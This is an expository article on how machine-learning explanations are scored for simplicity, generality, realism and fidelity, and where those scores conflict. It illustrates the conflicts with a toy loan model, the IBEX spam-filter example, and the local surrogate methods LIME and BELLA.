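# Simplicity, Generality and Realism in Machine-Learning Explanations: How They Are Defined and Scored, and Where They Conflict

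## What is asked of an explanation: simplicity, generality, realism and fidelity

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a yes or a no, or a patient's test results into a risk score. A training procedure fits the rule connecting the two to past data, without anyone writing it down, and the result may contain millions of adjustable numbers. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to show people why such a model gave a particular output. An explanation can be a sentence, an if-then rule, a list of scores for the features of the input, an example, or a simpler model that stands in for the complicated one.

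Much of the work treats the model as a black box, using its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Sokol and Flach explain in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) that a model may be opaque because its owner keeps the workings secret or because it is too complex for any human to follow. They treat opacity as a matter of degree because it depends on what the observer already knows. In their view, an explanation succeeds when it produces understanding in its audience.

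Testing for understanding takes experiments with people, so researchers also score properties that a program can compute, including four that matter here. Simplicity requires an explanation to be small. Generality requires it to hold for many inputs. Realism requires that the inputs used to build or state it could occur in the real data. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model's own outputs.

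Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input or the inputs near it (why did the lender refuse this applicant?), while a global explanation concerns all inputs (whom does the lender refuse?). Henin and Le Métayer, in *A Multi-layered Approach for Interactive Black-box Explanations*, represent scope as a set that contains a single input when the explanation is local and the whole dataset when it is global. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, adds a level in between for subgroups, called cohorts.

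The usual argument for local explanations is that they are easier to keep simple. A model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get a yes and inputs that get a no, can be arbitrarily complicated over the whole dataset and still be clear near any one point. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes this as a hypothesis and supports it indirectly, with the argument that if the boundary were tangled around every training example, the model would probably have memorised its data and would not be a good model. This is a reason to expect good models to have simple local explanations, but it does not guarantee one for a particular applicant.

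### A loan model with three features

A small invented model makes the scores easy to check by hand. It takes three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a job, has a high income, and has ever defaulted on a loan. It approves an application if and only if the applicant has a job and has never defaulted, so income makes no difference.

Three yes/no features allow eight combinations, but only six occur in this lender's population because nobody has a high income without a job. We assume these six are equally likely. The model approves the two in which the person has a job and no default, whether their income is high or low.

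### Fidelity and simplicity

An explanation that does not match the model describes some other model, which is why fidelity comes first. When the model sorts inputs into classes, the score is a share of inputs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes it as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

where $f_N(x)$ is the output of a neural network, $f_R(x)$ is the output of the rules that are meant to describe it, and $x$ ranges over a test set. When the model predicts a number, the score is an error instead. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, a method for explaining numerical predictions, take the root mean squared difference between the explanation's value and the model's.

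Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares the rules with the truth. Zhou shows that the two can be incompatible: if the network gets a test example wrong, the rules cannot match both its answer and the right one. In the loan case, if the model approves an applicant with a steady job and a clean record who will never repay, a faithful explanation has to approve them too. Zhou recommends choosing between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, and someone who wants to know how the network works should ignore accuracy. For the second person, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, since they cannot be describing it.

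Researchers were already scoring explanations for simplicity and fidelity in the 1990s. Zhou reports the standard framework, which Andrews and colleagues published in 1995 for rules extracted from neural networks. Its four criteria are fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules from different training sessions classify test examples alike, and comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. At about the same time, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to imitate it. Across four datasets, trees capped at 15 internal nodes agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples.

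Fidelity alone is too easy to achieve. A table listing the model's answer for all eight loan combinations would match the model perfectly, but it would use 24 feature values to express what "a job and no past default" expresses in two conditions. With thirty features, the table would have over a billion rows. Explanations are therefore also expected to be simple. *Explainability Fact Sheets* calls this parsimony and relates it to a rule of ordinary conversation, that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), a method that produces rules, lists simplicity as its first requirement, on the ground that experts can only use what they can understand.

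Simplicity is scored by counting features, conditions, rules or nodes, and the choice of unit can decide the result. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.2 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 20.1. But a single TREPAN node may test whether at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold, and counting symbols instead gives averages of 20.8 for TREPAN and 20.1 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that comprehensibility is hard to measure and use these counts as a stand-in for it.

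The number of conditions also doesn't measure how hard the terms are to understand. Sokol and Flach therefore distinguish complexity from length, because a patient will follow a diagnosis based on visible symptoms more easily than one based on the underlying biology, even if both have three conditions.

### Generality

Radulovic and colleagues use a medical example to show why generality is useful even in an explanation of one decision, though they admit that wanting it there may seem odd. A patient who is told that she has a high risk of diabetes because her body mass index is 27, her A1C level (a measure of long-run blood sugar) is 7% and her blood sugar is 210 mg/dL can draw no lesson from it. If she is told instead that people with an index above 25, an A1C above 6.5% and blood sugar of 200 mg/dL are generally at high risk, she learns the thresholds and can compare her own values with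 them.

The usual score for generality is coverage, which Sokol and Flach want because people apply an explanation to similar cases whether or not it holds there. Their *Explainability Fact Sheets* defines it as the number of instances the explanation applies to divided by the total number. Suppose a loan applicant has a job, a low income and a past default. "The model refuses anyone with a job, a low income and a default" is true and covers one of the six real combinations of these features. "The model refuses anyone with a default" is also true, but it is shorter and covers three of the six. An explanation often becomes both simpler and more general in this way when a condition can be dropped without reducing fidelity.

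An explanation's coverage is useful only if the reader knows which inputs it leaves out. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a framework for documenting explanations over a model's working life, in which developers specify the conditions under which their explanation does not cover an input. In its worked example, the explanation is a set of rules, each of which covers a box in the space of inputs. If an input falls outside every box, the explanation visibly fails to cover it, and the system has to update the explanation.

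Philosophers of science have a more ambitious argument for breadth. James Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. An explanation therefore needs a generalisation that links changes in some variable to changes in the outcome, and it needs the variable's actual value. The generalisation must be right about the actual case, at least approximately, and about at least one altered case with a different outcome. This explanation meets the requirements: "The model approves employed people without a default and refuses employed people with one, and this applicant has one." A list of the applicant's features followed by "refused" fails because it covers no case with a different outcome.

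Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock built a notion of explanatory depth on this. An explanation is deeper when its generalisation answers more such questions correctly, either by covering more cases or by being more accurate about the cases it already covers. Accuracy here means being right about the thing explained, which amounts to fidelity when that thing is a model. For example, "the model approves everyone without a default" and "the model approves everyone with a job and no default, and nobody else" both cover unemployed applicants with clean records. Only the longer statement is right about them, so on this account its extra condition makes it deeper.

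Adding irrelevant alternatives can make an explanation broader but worse. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things. "It pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since it also covers crimson. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out that one could broaden the explanation further by saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, or somebody gave it food, or somebody tickled its chin. That covers still more pecking but explains this peck worse. Similarly, "Refused for having no job or a past default" covers all four real combinations that the loan model refuses, but half of it is useless to an applicant who has a job. Thomas Blanchard proposes preferring the broader statement only if it adds nothing irrelevant to the case at hand. Coverage scores don't include this condition, so a method that maximises coverage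 won't apply it unless someone adds it.

Sokol and Flach reach a similar conclusion in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, drawing on research into how people picture the systems they use. They contrast completeness, how well an understanding holds overall, with soundness, how exactly it fits one case. An understanding that is complete but not sound tends to be too broad to inform anybody, and one that is sound but not complete is too narrow to use in other cases. They think the right balance depends on the person, which is plausible but doesn't give someone designing a score a number for that balance.

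### Realism

Many methods learn about a black box by generating inputs and observing the outputs, but some of those inputs may not describe anyone. Realism is the requirement that they describe someone. It is scored either as the input's probability under the data distribution (the relative frequency of each input in the population the model serves) or as its distance from the nearest real example.

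Realism matters for two reasons. An applicant cannot act on advice to become an unemployed high earner, and the model's prediction for such a person has little basis because its training data contained no similar cases. Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* makes the second point about altered examples that fall where training data are sparse, and says nobody should trust them without further investigation. The requirement has since spread beyond academic papers. *How to make AI explainable*, from the French telecoms company Orange, names realism as a desirable property alongside "loyalty", its word for fidelity.

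Probability and distance can give different results when used to score realism. An unemployed high earner with no past default has probability zero in the loan population. But changing only the applicant's job or income gives a case that does occur in the population, so a distance score would rate the original as close to realistic.

Unrealistic inputs are also easy to produce by accident. When TREPAN needs a new example to query the network, it draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to any conditions already fixed higher up the tree. In the loan population, one applicant in three has a high income and one in three has no job, but no applicant has both. With no conditions fixed, TREPAN would draw the two values separately and combine them in one query out of nine. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on held-out examples from the datasets, so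 this affects how TREPAN builds a tree, not the percentages they report.

### A first conflict

Radulovic and colleagues call the conflict among these requirements obvious. People use complex models because simple ones predict less well, so a simple imitation of a complex model will usually miss something. SHAP, which divides one output among the features of one input, is an extreme case in their measurements. It had zero error and zero coverage on all twelve datasets, because each SHAP explanation reproduces its own output exactly and applies to no other input. *ProfileXAI* (2025) reports a comparison in which no method was best on every measure. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, had the best trade-off between fidelity and stability, Anchor's if-then rules were the sparsest, and users were most satisfied with SHAP.

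The statement "approve if no default" can be read as a complete imitation of the loan model: approve everyone without a past default and refuse everyone else. It has one condition, while the true rule has two. The table gives its fidelity, and that of some rivals, on three sets of inputs.

| Statement | Conditions | Six real combinations | All eight combinations | Four real combinations with a job |
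|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if job and no default | 2 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Approve if no default | 1 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Approve if job | 1 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Approve if high income | 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

The fidelity of "Approve if no default" depends on which cases are counted, though the statement and the model do not change. Among real applicants it is 83% faithful, and its only error is on the unemployed person with a low income and no default. Across all eight combinations it is 75% faithful, because the count adds an error on an unemployed high earner, a combination not found among real applicants. Among people with jobs it makes no errors, so as a local explanation for an employed applicant it is as faithful as the full rule and half as long. An unemployed applicant who reads it without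 that restriction will think that having no default guarantees approval.

The choice of inputs also changes which short statement is best. On the six real combinations, "approve if no default" is the best statement with fewer than two conditions. On all eight, it ties with "approve if job" and "refuse everyone". Simplicity would break the tie in favour of "refuse everyone", which has no conditions.

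That is a reason to count only real inputs, but the income row gives a reason to count the others too. On the real combinations, "approve if high income" does as well as "approve if job", although the model uses the job and ignores the income. Their scores differ only when the count includes unemployed high earners, whom the model refuses. A lender who wants to know how the statement will perform on next month's applicants should leave those combinations out, while an auditor who wants to know which features the model responds to has a reason to include them.

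## IBEX: letting the user set the requirements

An auditor and a refused loan applicant may need different explanations of the same model, so a balance of simplicity, generality and realism that suits one may not suit the other. IBEX (Interactive Black-box Explanations), a prototype by Henin and Le Métayer, starts from the person and the purpose. In *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations* (2021), they let people make requests at different levels of abstraction, depending on their expertise and motivation. Someone who knows nothing about explanation methods can still describe who she is and what she wants to know.

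### The context of a request

The same fact can have several correct explanations. etalab-ia's *Atelier AMI IA 2 #3* (2020), the slides of a French government workshop that included a presentation of IBEX, gives three for why a car is red: it reflects light with a wavelength of 655 nanometres, somebody painted it red, and nobody painted it blue. Someone who had expected a blue car probably wants the third.

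A request in IBEX has a context with three parts: the focus (local or global), the user's profile (technical expert, domain expert, auditor or lay user) and the objective (to improve the system, trust it, challenge it or take action). A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change would be a lay user with a local focus and the objective of taking action. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably choose a global focus and might want to challenge the model. Henin and Le Métayer acknowledge that their profiles simplify earlier classifications of users, and give practical reasons for the simplification.

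Real users can be harder to match to a single objective. The workshop's worked example is the algorithm that France's Agence de la Biomédecine uses to offer donor hearts to patients on a waiting list, with about 800 candidates and 500 transplants a year. Transplant doctors want to understand the algorithm so that they can adapt their patients' care, but they also help to find faults in it. etalab-ia also lists some doctors and patients as wanting to manipulate it, since a patient might get a heart sooner. IBEX has no such objective, but someone who wants to game a system can ask for the same explanation as someone who wants to act on it honestly. For example, if a lender tells applicants that a job counts and income doesn't, an applicant without a job could respond by finding one or by forging proof of employment.

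The heart example also shows that meeting an objective may depend on more than the explanation. There was no procedure for contesting an allocation at the time, so even a perfect explanation would not have enabled anyone to challenge one. Henin, who studied this system during his doctorate, also published a framework with Le Métayer for contesting and justifying algorithmic decisions.

Besides the context, which consists of words, IBEX needs two numerical thresholds. Henin and Le Métayer set these at 10 and 50 in the "current version", so the values are prototype settings that the designers could change.

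### Sampling: choosing the inputs to query

Henin and Le Métayer divide black-box explanation into sampling, which selects the inputs to send to the model, and generation, which analyses the outputs and builds the explanation. They had already proposed this division in *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)* to compare and classify black-box methods. LIME, for example, samples altered versions of one input and generates a simple model that fits the outputs.

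The example for IBEX is a spam filter that has marked an email as spam. The email consists of a sentence of greeting and the signature "Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria". One way to sample is to delete the signature and run the filter again. If the output changes, the signature matters, but deleting it doesn't show which of its features matter. Another way is to replace it with signatures taken from real emails. The replacements are "Alan Turing", "Claude Shannon" and, in lower case, "frank rosenblatt". These differ in length and capitalization, so the filter's output can help show whether either affects its decision.

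Taking the signatures from real emails makes the samples more realistic, but the combinations can still be unrealistic. The greeting and the signature are both real, but nobody sent this greeting with Alan Turing's name under it. That probably does little harm in an email, but in the loan population the same method can produce an unemployed high earner, as TREPAN's separate draws could. For an applicant with a job, a high income and no past default, replacing her job status with that of a randomly chosen applicant produces an impossible sample one time in three.

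Replacing job and income with values from the same person avoids this. With her clean record unchanged, the possible samples are an employed high earner, an employed low earner and an unemployed low earner, all of whom occur in the population. These samples also distinguish two statements that tied on the six real combinations in the first section. "Approve if job" matches the model on all three samples, and "approve if high income" matches it on two. Requiring realistic samples has no drawback here, but someone has to know that job and income belong together. Some explanation methods let the user supply such knowledge as constraints on the inputs the method may generate.

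The choice of samples also limits how general the explanation can be. All the emails in the spam example have the same greeting, so they cannot show whether the filter would treat the same signatures differently below other text. The evidence for a rule such as "long signatures are spam" comes from variations on one email, even though the rule sounds as if it applies to every email. If the user wants a global explanation, the samples have to represent the whole dataset.

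### Generation: rules for four emails

Once the filter has classified the samples, IBEX can generate a set of rules that imitates the filter's answers. In the example, simplicity is measured by the number of rules, and fidelity by the number of samples on which the rules agree with the filter. The shorter of Henin and Le Métayer's two explanations marks an email as spam if its signature has more than 20 characters. The longer one also marks emails whose signature has no capital letters. The table shows the results for both on the four samples, along with a third explanation that is not in the original example.

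| Signature | Characters | Filter's answer | Spam if over 20 characters | Spam if over 20 characters or no capitals | Spam if over 15 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria | 35 | Spam | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Alan Turing | 11 | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| Claude Shannon | 14 | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| frank rosenblatt | 16 | Spam | Not spam | Spam | Spam |
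| Number of rules | | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fidelity | | | 75% | 100% | 100% |

One of the two original explanations has fewer rules and the other has higher fidelity, so a lay user might choose the first and a technical expert the second. Options like these, where improving one score means worsening another, form a Pareto front.

The conflict disappears if the cut-off moves from 20 characters to 15, because a single rule then matches the filter on every sample. But a perfect fidelity score on a handful of samples is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model. The four samples here are too few to distinguish the 15-character rule from the two-rule explanation, so the filter may not use a 15-character limit. Querying the filter with "Katherine Johnson" could distinguish them. The name has 17 characters and two capital letters, so the 15-character rule classifies it as spam and the two-rule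 explanation does not.

The simplicity score has a problem too, because two explanations of the same decisions can score differently. By the usual convention, conditions joined by "and" form one rule and "or" starts another, so the longer spam explanation has two rules. But it can also be written as one rule, "an email is not spam if its signature has at most 20 characters and contains a capital letter." Similarly, "approve if the applicant has a job and no default" is one rule, while "refuse if the applicant has no job or has a default" is two, although they describe identical decisions. A lender's explanation would therefore get a lower simplicity score if it described refusals instead of approvals.

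Counting rules also doesn't reflect how long each rule is. "Approve if no default" and "approve if job and no default" both count as one rule, so leaving out the job doesn't improve simplicity by this measure. Counting conditions would fix both problems in the loan example.

### What makes an explanation hard to follow

Limits on the size of an explanation often start from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conjecture that people can handle about seven elements at a time, plus or minus two. The conjecture doesn't specify what counts as an element. In an explanation, an element could be a feature, a condition, a rule or a concept the reader has to learn first, and these give very different limits.

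Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, designed experiments that separate several of these. Their explanations were lists of rules, and they manipulated three kinds of size:

- For length, they used explanations of 2, 5 or 10 lines, and between 2 and 5 terms in the part of a rule that states the output.
- For new concepts, which they call cognitive chunks, they introduced 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. They either gave each combination a name and referred to it later, or wrote it out inside the rules.
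- For repetition, they made the conditions that described the input appear 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the explanation, while the number of lines and the length of the clauses stayed the same.

The loan model shows why the second of these matters for scoring. A lender could define "reliable" as having a job and no past default, and then write "approve if reliable". This raises the line count from one to two. But if the lender has ten loan products whose rules all depend on the same two conditions, the definition removes ten conditions from those rules. Whether it saves the reader any effort depends on how easily she can remember what "reliable" means, and no count of rules or conditions measures that.

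Counting rules and conditions is even worse at capturing repetition. Suppose an unemployed applicant reads a policy of five rules. If only one mentions unemployment, she can go straight to it, but if four do, she has to check the other conditions in each of the four to see whether it applies to her. Both policies could have the same number of rules and conditions, so a simplicity score that ignored repetition would rate them as equally simple.

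The experimental task matters as much as the explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) used a similar design, with explanations of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Participants saw an input, an explanation and an output, and had to say whether the output was consistent with the other two. The researchers recorded how many seconds each answer took and whether it was correct. The outputs were consistent half the time, so a participant who always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

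The questions came from two domains, recipes and medicine. One participant might answer a dozen recipe questions about length, while another answered ten patient questions about repeated terms. The researchers gave participants a dictionary of drug names and their categories. Otherwise, someone who already knew the drugs would have had fewer concepts to look up, and the experiment would have measured medical knowledge as well as the difficulty of the explanation.

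This task tests whether people can apply an explanation, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. A participant who reads "approve if no default" would correctly say that it is consistent with approving an unemployed applicant who has never defaulted, although the loan model refuses that applicant. A short, unfaithful explanation could therefore do very well in such an experiment. A designer can use these results to guide a simplicity scale, but not to decide how much fidelity to give up for a simpler explanation.

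The task also doesn't match every objective in IBEX. An applicant who wants to take action looks for a change that would produce the output she wants. To check an output against a policy, she only has to find the rules that apply to her, but to find the easiest change, she may have to compare rules that don't yet apply. An explanation that is quick to check could be slow to act on, so a size limit based on checking may be too high for her.

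Users' preferences are another possible guide, but users don't always prefer the smallest explanation, as their satisfaction with SHAP in *ProfileXAI* showed. A designer who sets simplicity by user profile therefore has to decide whether to aim for speed, correct use or satisfaction, because one setting may not be best for all three.

### Lists of requirements from 2025 and 2026

Recent lists of requirements cover more ground than the scores in the spam example. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2025, start from an existing set of 17 properties and reduce it to six:

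- faithfulness to the model's behaviour, which is fidelity under another name
- robustness to small changes in the input
- intuitiveness for lay users
- verifiability against expert knowledge
- actionability, meaning that the explanation suggests something to do
- scalability to large models

The framework resembles IBEX in that it also derives priorities from the person and the purpose. Its four audiences are the company that provides the model, the organisation that deploys it, the auditor, and the subject of the decision. But it also derives priorities from the application, using the high-risk areas of the EU's AI Act, whose Article 86 establishes a right to an explanation. In IBEX, the context covers the person's focus, profile and objective, but does not separately include what the model decides.

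Krutský and colleagues demonstrate this with software that watches students through a camera and estimates whether they are cheating. They classify it as surveillance, which calls for intuitiveness so that students can understand decisions about them. A school considering the software also wants to check it against its own experience of cheating, which adds robustness and verifiability to the requirements. A loan model falls under access to resources, where the framework favours verifiability and actionability. A refused applicant who wants to change the outcome also needs intuitiveness.

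These priorities would help the lender choose between kinds of explanation, but they don't set how intuitive or actionable an explanation has to be, and the definitions have no units. "Approve if job and no default" is more faithful across all applicants than "approve if no default", though the shorter statement may be more intuitive. Krutský and colleagues consider an unfaithful explanation useless at best and possibly harmful, which is a strong reason to prefer the more faithful statement. But the framework doesn't establish whether 83% fidelity is enough.

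Generality and realism also don't fit neatly into the list. Krutský and colleagues treat coverage separately, because they use the word for the choice between local and global explanations. Realism is not on the list, and robustness partly conflicts with it, since they count an explanation as less robust if it fails on examples outside the data distribution. By that standard, an explanation of the loan model should also hold for unemployed high earners, even though a lender interested only in real applicants would leave them out.

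*How should an explanation be?*, also from 2025, proposes an even wider list of five technical and five legal requirements and maps the relations within and between the two sets. *Explainability in Context* (2025) arranges the work in three layers, one for algorithms and domain knowledge, one for human users and one for society, and uses large language models to write accessible explanations in the social layer. This could make an explanation easier to read without removing any rules, but it could also reduce fidelity. For example, "a job and no past default" could become "a good financial record", so the lender would have to score the rewritten text again.

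*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) takes a long list of requirements from the literature and rates each one's connection to various categories as strong, intermediate or weak. One set of categories concerns what a requirement applies to. Faithfulness applies to the method that produces explanations, complexity to the explanation as something people read, and trust to the people who read it. A strong rating therefore shows which category a requirement belongs to and doesn't measure how simple an explanation is.

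Its argument that the requirements depend on one another is more useful to someone setting them. Trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness, so treating them all as equal targets is a mistake. It also classes complexity as a requirement that people value as a means to something else. This gives a reason to let a user adjust simplicity more freely than fidelity. She loses little if a longer explanation still serves her purpose, but she has no basis for trusting an unfaithful one.

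*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* recommends mapping these dependencies first, then checking what is technically feasible, and only then defining a narrow task on which researchers can compare methods numerically. For the loan model, a lender could show refused applicants an explanation, ask each to name a realistic change that would get them approved, and count how many of those changes would lead the model to approve them. That count would reflect simplicity, because applicants have to understand the explanation, and fidelity, because the changes they name have to work on the model. It would measure both only for applicants who want to take action, and an auditor would need a different task.

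## Local surrogate models: complexity against fidelity and coverage

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. TREPAN's decision trees are global surrogates. A local surrogate only has to imitate the model near one input, so it can often be much simpler, but someone has to decide how large a region around that input it should cover.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, one of the most popular local surrogate methods, in 2016. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, describe how it works:

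1. LIME translates the input into yes/no features that a person can read, such as "income between $30,000 and $40,000". Each starts at 1, because it is true of the input.
2. It makes altered copies of the input by randomly switching some of the 1s to 0s.
3. It turns each copy back into an ordinary input and queries the model. Where a yes/no feature stands for a range of values, LIME picks one at random.
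4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with at most *K* non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z')]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the input to explain, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its yes/no version and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The sum measures local error, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients.

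The weights determine how large a region the explanation covers. A common formula is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With a width of 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. With a width of 3, these become 0.89 and 0.64, so the farther copy has about 70% of the weight of the closer one. The weights never reach zero, so they don't give the reader a distance at which the explanation stops applying.

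### How the reach changes the explanation

An example with one feature shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model's output is $x^3 - x$ and we want to explain it at $x = 0$. If we sample evenly between $-r$ and $r$ and fit a straight line by least squares, the slope is $0.6r^2 - 1$.

| Reach ($r$) | Slope of the line | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
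| 2 | +1.40 | 1.21 |

Increasing $x$ lowers the output in the narrow explanations but raises it in the widest one. Each line is the best fit for its own range, and the lines differ because the model behaves differently over short and long distances.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats this reach as a third quantity alongside complexity and fidelity. The paper calls it coverage and models it as the radius of a sphere around the input. In most of the experiments, 2,000 points are sampled uniformly from inside the sphere and weighted equally, so the radius replaces LIME's kernel width. Coverage in this sense is a distance rather than a share of the population, so a sphere of a given radius might contain half of a lender's applicants or none of them.

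Their main test uses the half-moons dataset, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. They trained a neural network to separate the crescents, chose one point to explain, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no outputs) at each of four radii. The coefficient of the first feature was positive at the largest radius and negative at the three smaller ones. Fidelity improved with each of the first two reductions in radius, and both fidelity and the coefficients changed little with the third.

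So a user who wants to know whether increasing that feature would help gets opposite answers from the widest surrogate and the narrower ones. This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that adapt to the case at hand, lists the paradox among the ways a single global model can fail on a mixed population.

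Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates at many radii and watching how the explanation changes, rather than assuming that one radius is right. To see how much of the change was due to chance, they trained 500 surrogates at every radius, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell, the surrogates varied slightly more, and one coefficient moved from negative to positive.

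This repetition helps to distinguish two kinds of instability. If surrogates with the same radius disagree, the samples are probably too small. If they agree at each radius but change between radii, the model behaves differently at different scales. Poyiadzi and colleagues used 200 points to make the variation easier to see, so it should be roughly three times as large as with 2,000.

They also tested surrogates whose complexity could vary. On a toy dataset of circles, decision trees with no size limit kept good fidelity at every radius and got smaller as the radius shrank. On a diabetes dataset, they split a numerical outcome at the median to make it binary, then fitted logistic regressions with a lasso penalty. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes some of them to exactly zero.

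For each radius, they started with a penalty strong enough to remove every feature, then relaxed it step by step, recording the accuracy and the number of non-zero coefficients. The resulting lasso path shows which features enter the model and in what order. With smaller radii, and therefore less coverage, accuracy along the path was generally higher, and the early part of the path used fewer features.

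That improvement can be trivial, because a small enough sphere may lie entirely on one side of the decision boundary, where the rule "always refuse" matches the model perfectly and uses no features. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate, simple explanation of a tiny region would probably not be much use, which is why they score coverage.

A sphere also describes "nearby" poorly when there are many features. With two features, a quarter of the uniform samples fall within half the radius. With ten, only one in 1,024 does, or about two of the 2,000 points, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to points in the outer part of the sphere. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that problems with many features need larger samples, and suggest replacing the sphere with an ellipsoid that extends further along some features than others.

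With three quantities, a designer can fix one and study the other two. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe three such problems:

- With coverage fixed, find the most accurate linear model that has at most *k* non-zero coefficients. Repeating this for different values of *k* shows what each extra feature gains.
- With a minimum accuracy fixed, see how complexity has to change as coverage grows.
- With the maximum number of features fixed, see how accuracy changes as coverage grows. The half-moons test is an example, since every surrogate used the same two features.

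If a lender has room for only three reasons in a refusal letter, the number of features is fixed. If a regulator instead required explanations to match the model 95% of the time, the fixed quantity would be accuracy.

### BELLA: looking for a larger neighbourhood

BELLA chooses the neighbourhood automatically, looking for a large one in which a linear equation still fits well. Radulovic and colleagues designed it for numerical predictions. It ranks every point in a dataset by distance from the input and starts with the nearest ones, using at least twice as many points as there are features. It fits an equation to these points, then keeps adding points and refitting until it has used the whole dataset. Each time, it removes features that largely duplicate others, uses the lasso to choose among the rest, and fits an ordinary linear regression on those it keeps.

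BELLA keeps the neighbourhood with the highest value of

$$1 - \frac{\delta + t\sigma/\sqrt{N}}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the equation's mean squared error on the $N$ points in the neighbourhood, and $\mu$ is the error it would have if its predictions were paired with those points at random. The term $t\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ is a margin of error, where $\sigma$ measures how much the errors vary and the confidence level sets $t$. The margin shrinks as $N$ grows, so if two equations fit equally well, the one with more points in its neighbourhood scores better.

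This reward for coverage shrinks quickly as the neighbourhood grows. Going from 100 points to 400 halves the margin, but adding 300 points to 10,000 barely changes it. The random error $\mu$ also tends to grow with the neighbourhood, because distant points have more varied outputs. The score can therefore improve even when the equation's absolute error increases.

In one example, a black box predicts that a telephone customer is worth $551 to the company. BELLA's equation uses four features (call time, age, frequency of text messages and the number of different people called), gives a value of about $557, and applies to 476 other customers. A user can calculate a value for any of these customers by putting their details into the equation. LIME's coefficients can't be used this way because they apply to its yes/no features rather than the original ones.

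Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, SHAP and MAPLE, which uses random forests to weight training examples. The table shows averages over twelve datasets, with a neural network as the black box. Robustness measures how similar an input's explanation is to those of its five nearest neighbours, with 1 meaning identical.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the model (normalised) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
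| Training data covered | 3.8% | 0% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Size of explanation (normalised) | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Median time in seconds | 2.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.60 |

LIME lets users set the size of its explanations, and Radulovic and colleagues matched it to the size of BELLA's. At that size, BELLA had about half of LIME's error. BELLA had more error than MAPLE, but its explanations were about 40% smaller and covered twice as much data. On a dataset about wind, a single equation covered all the training data, so the explanation was effectively global.

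The coverage figures are not quite comparable, because coverage is counted differently for each method. For BELLA it is the number of points in the chosen neighbourhood, and for MAPLE the number with a weight above zero, however small. For LIME it is the number that fall within all the feature ranges listed in the explanation, which excludes most of the data when the list is long. These differences may account for some of the thirteenfold gap between LIME and BELLA.

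The error row measures fidelity only at the explained input, so it doesn't show how well BELLA's equation predicts the model's outputs for the other points it covers. Radulovic and colleagues say they could reduce BELLA's error by giving the explained input more weight, but then the equation would no longer hold with the same margin of error across its whole neighbourhood.

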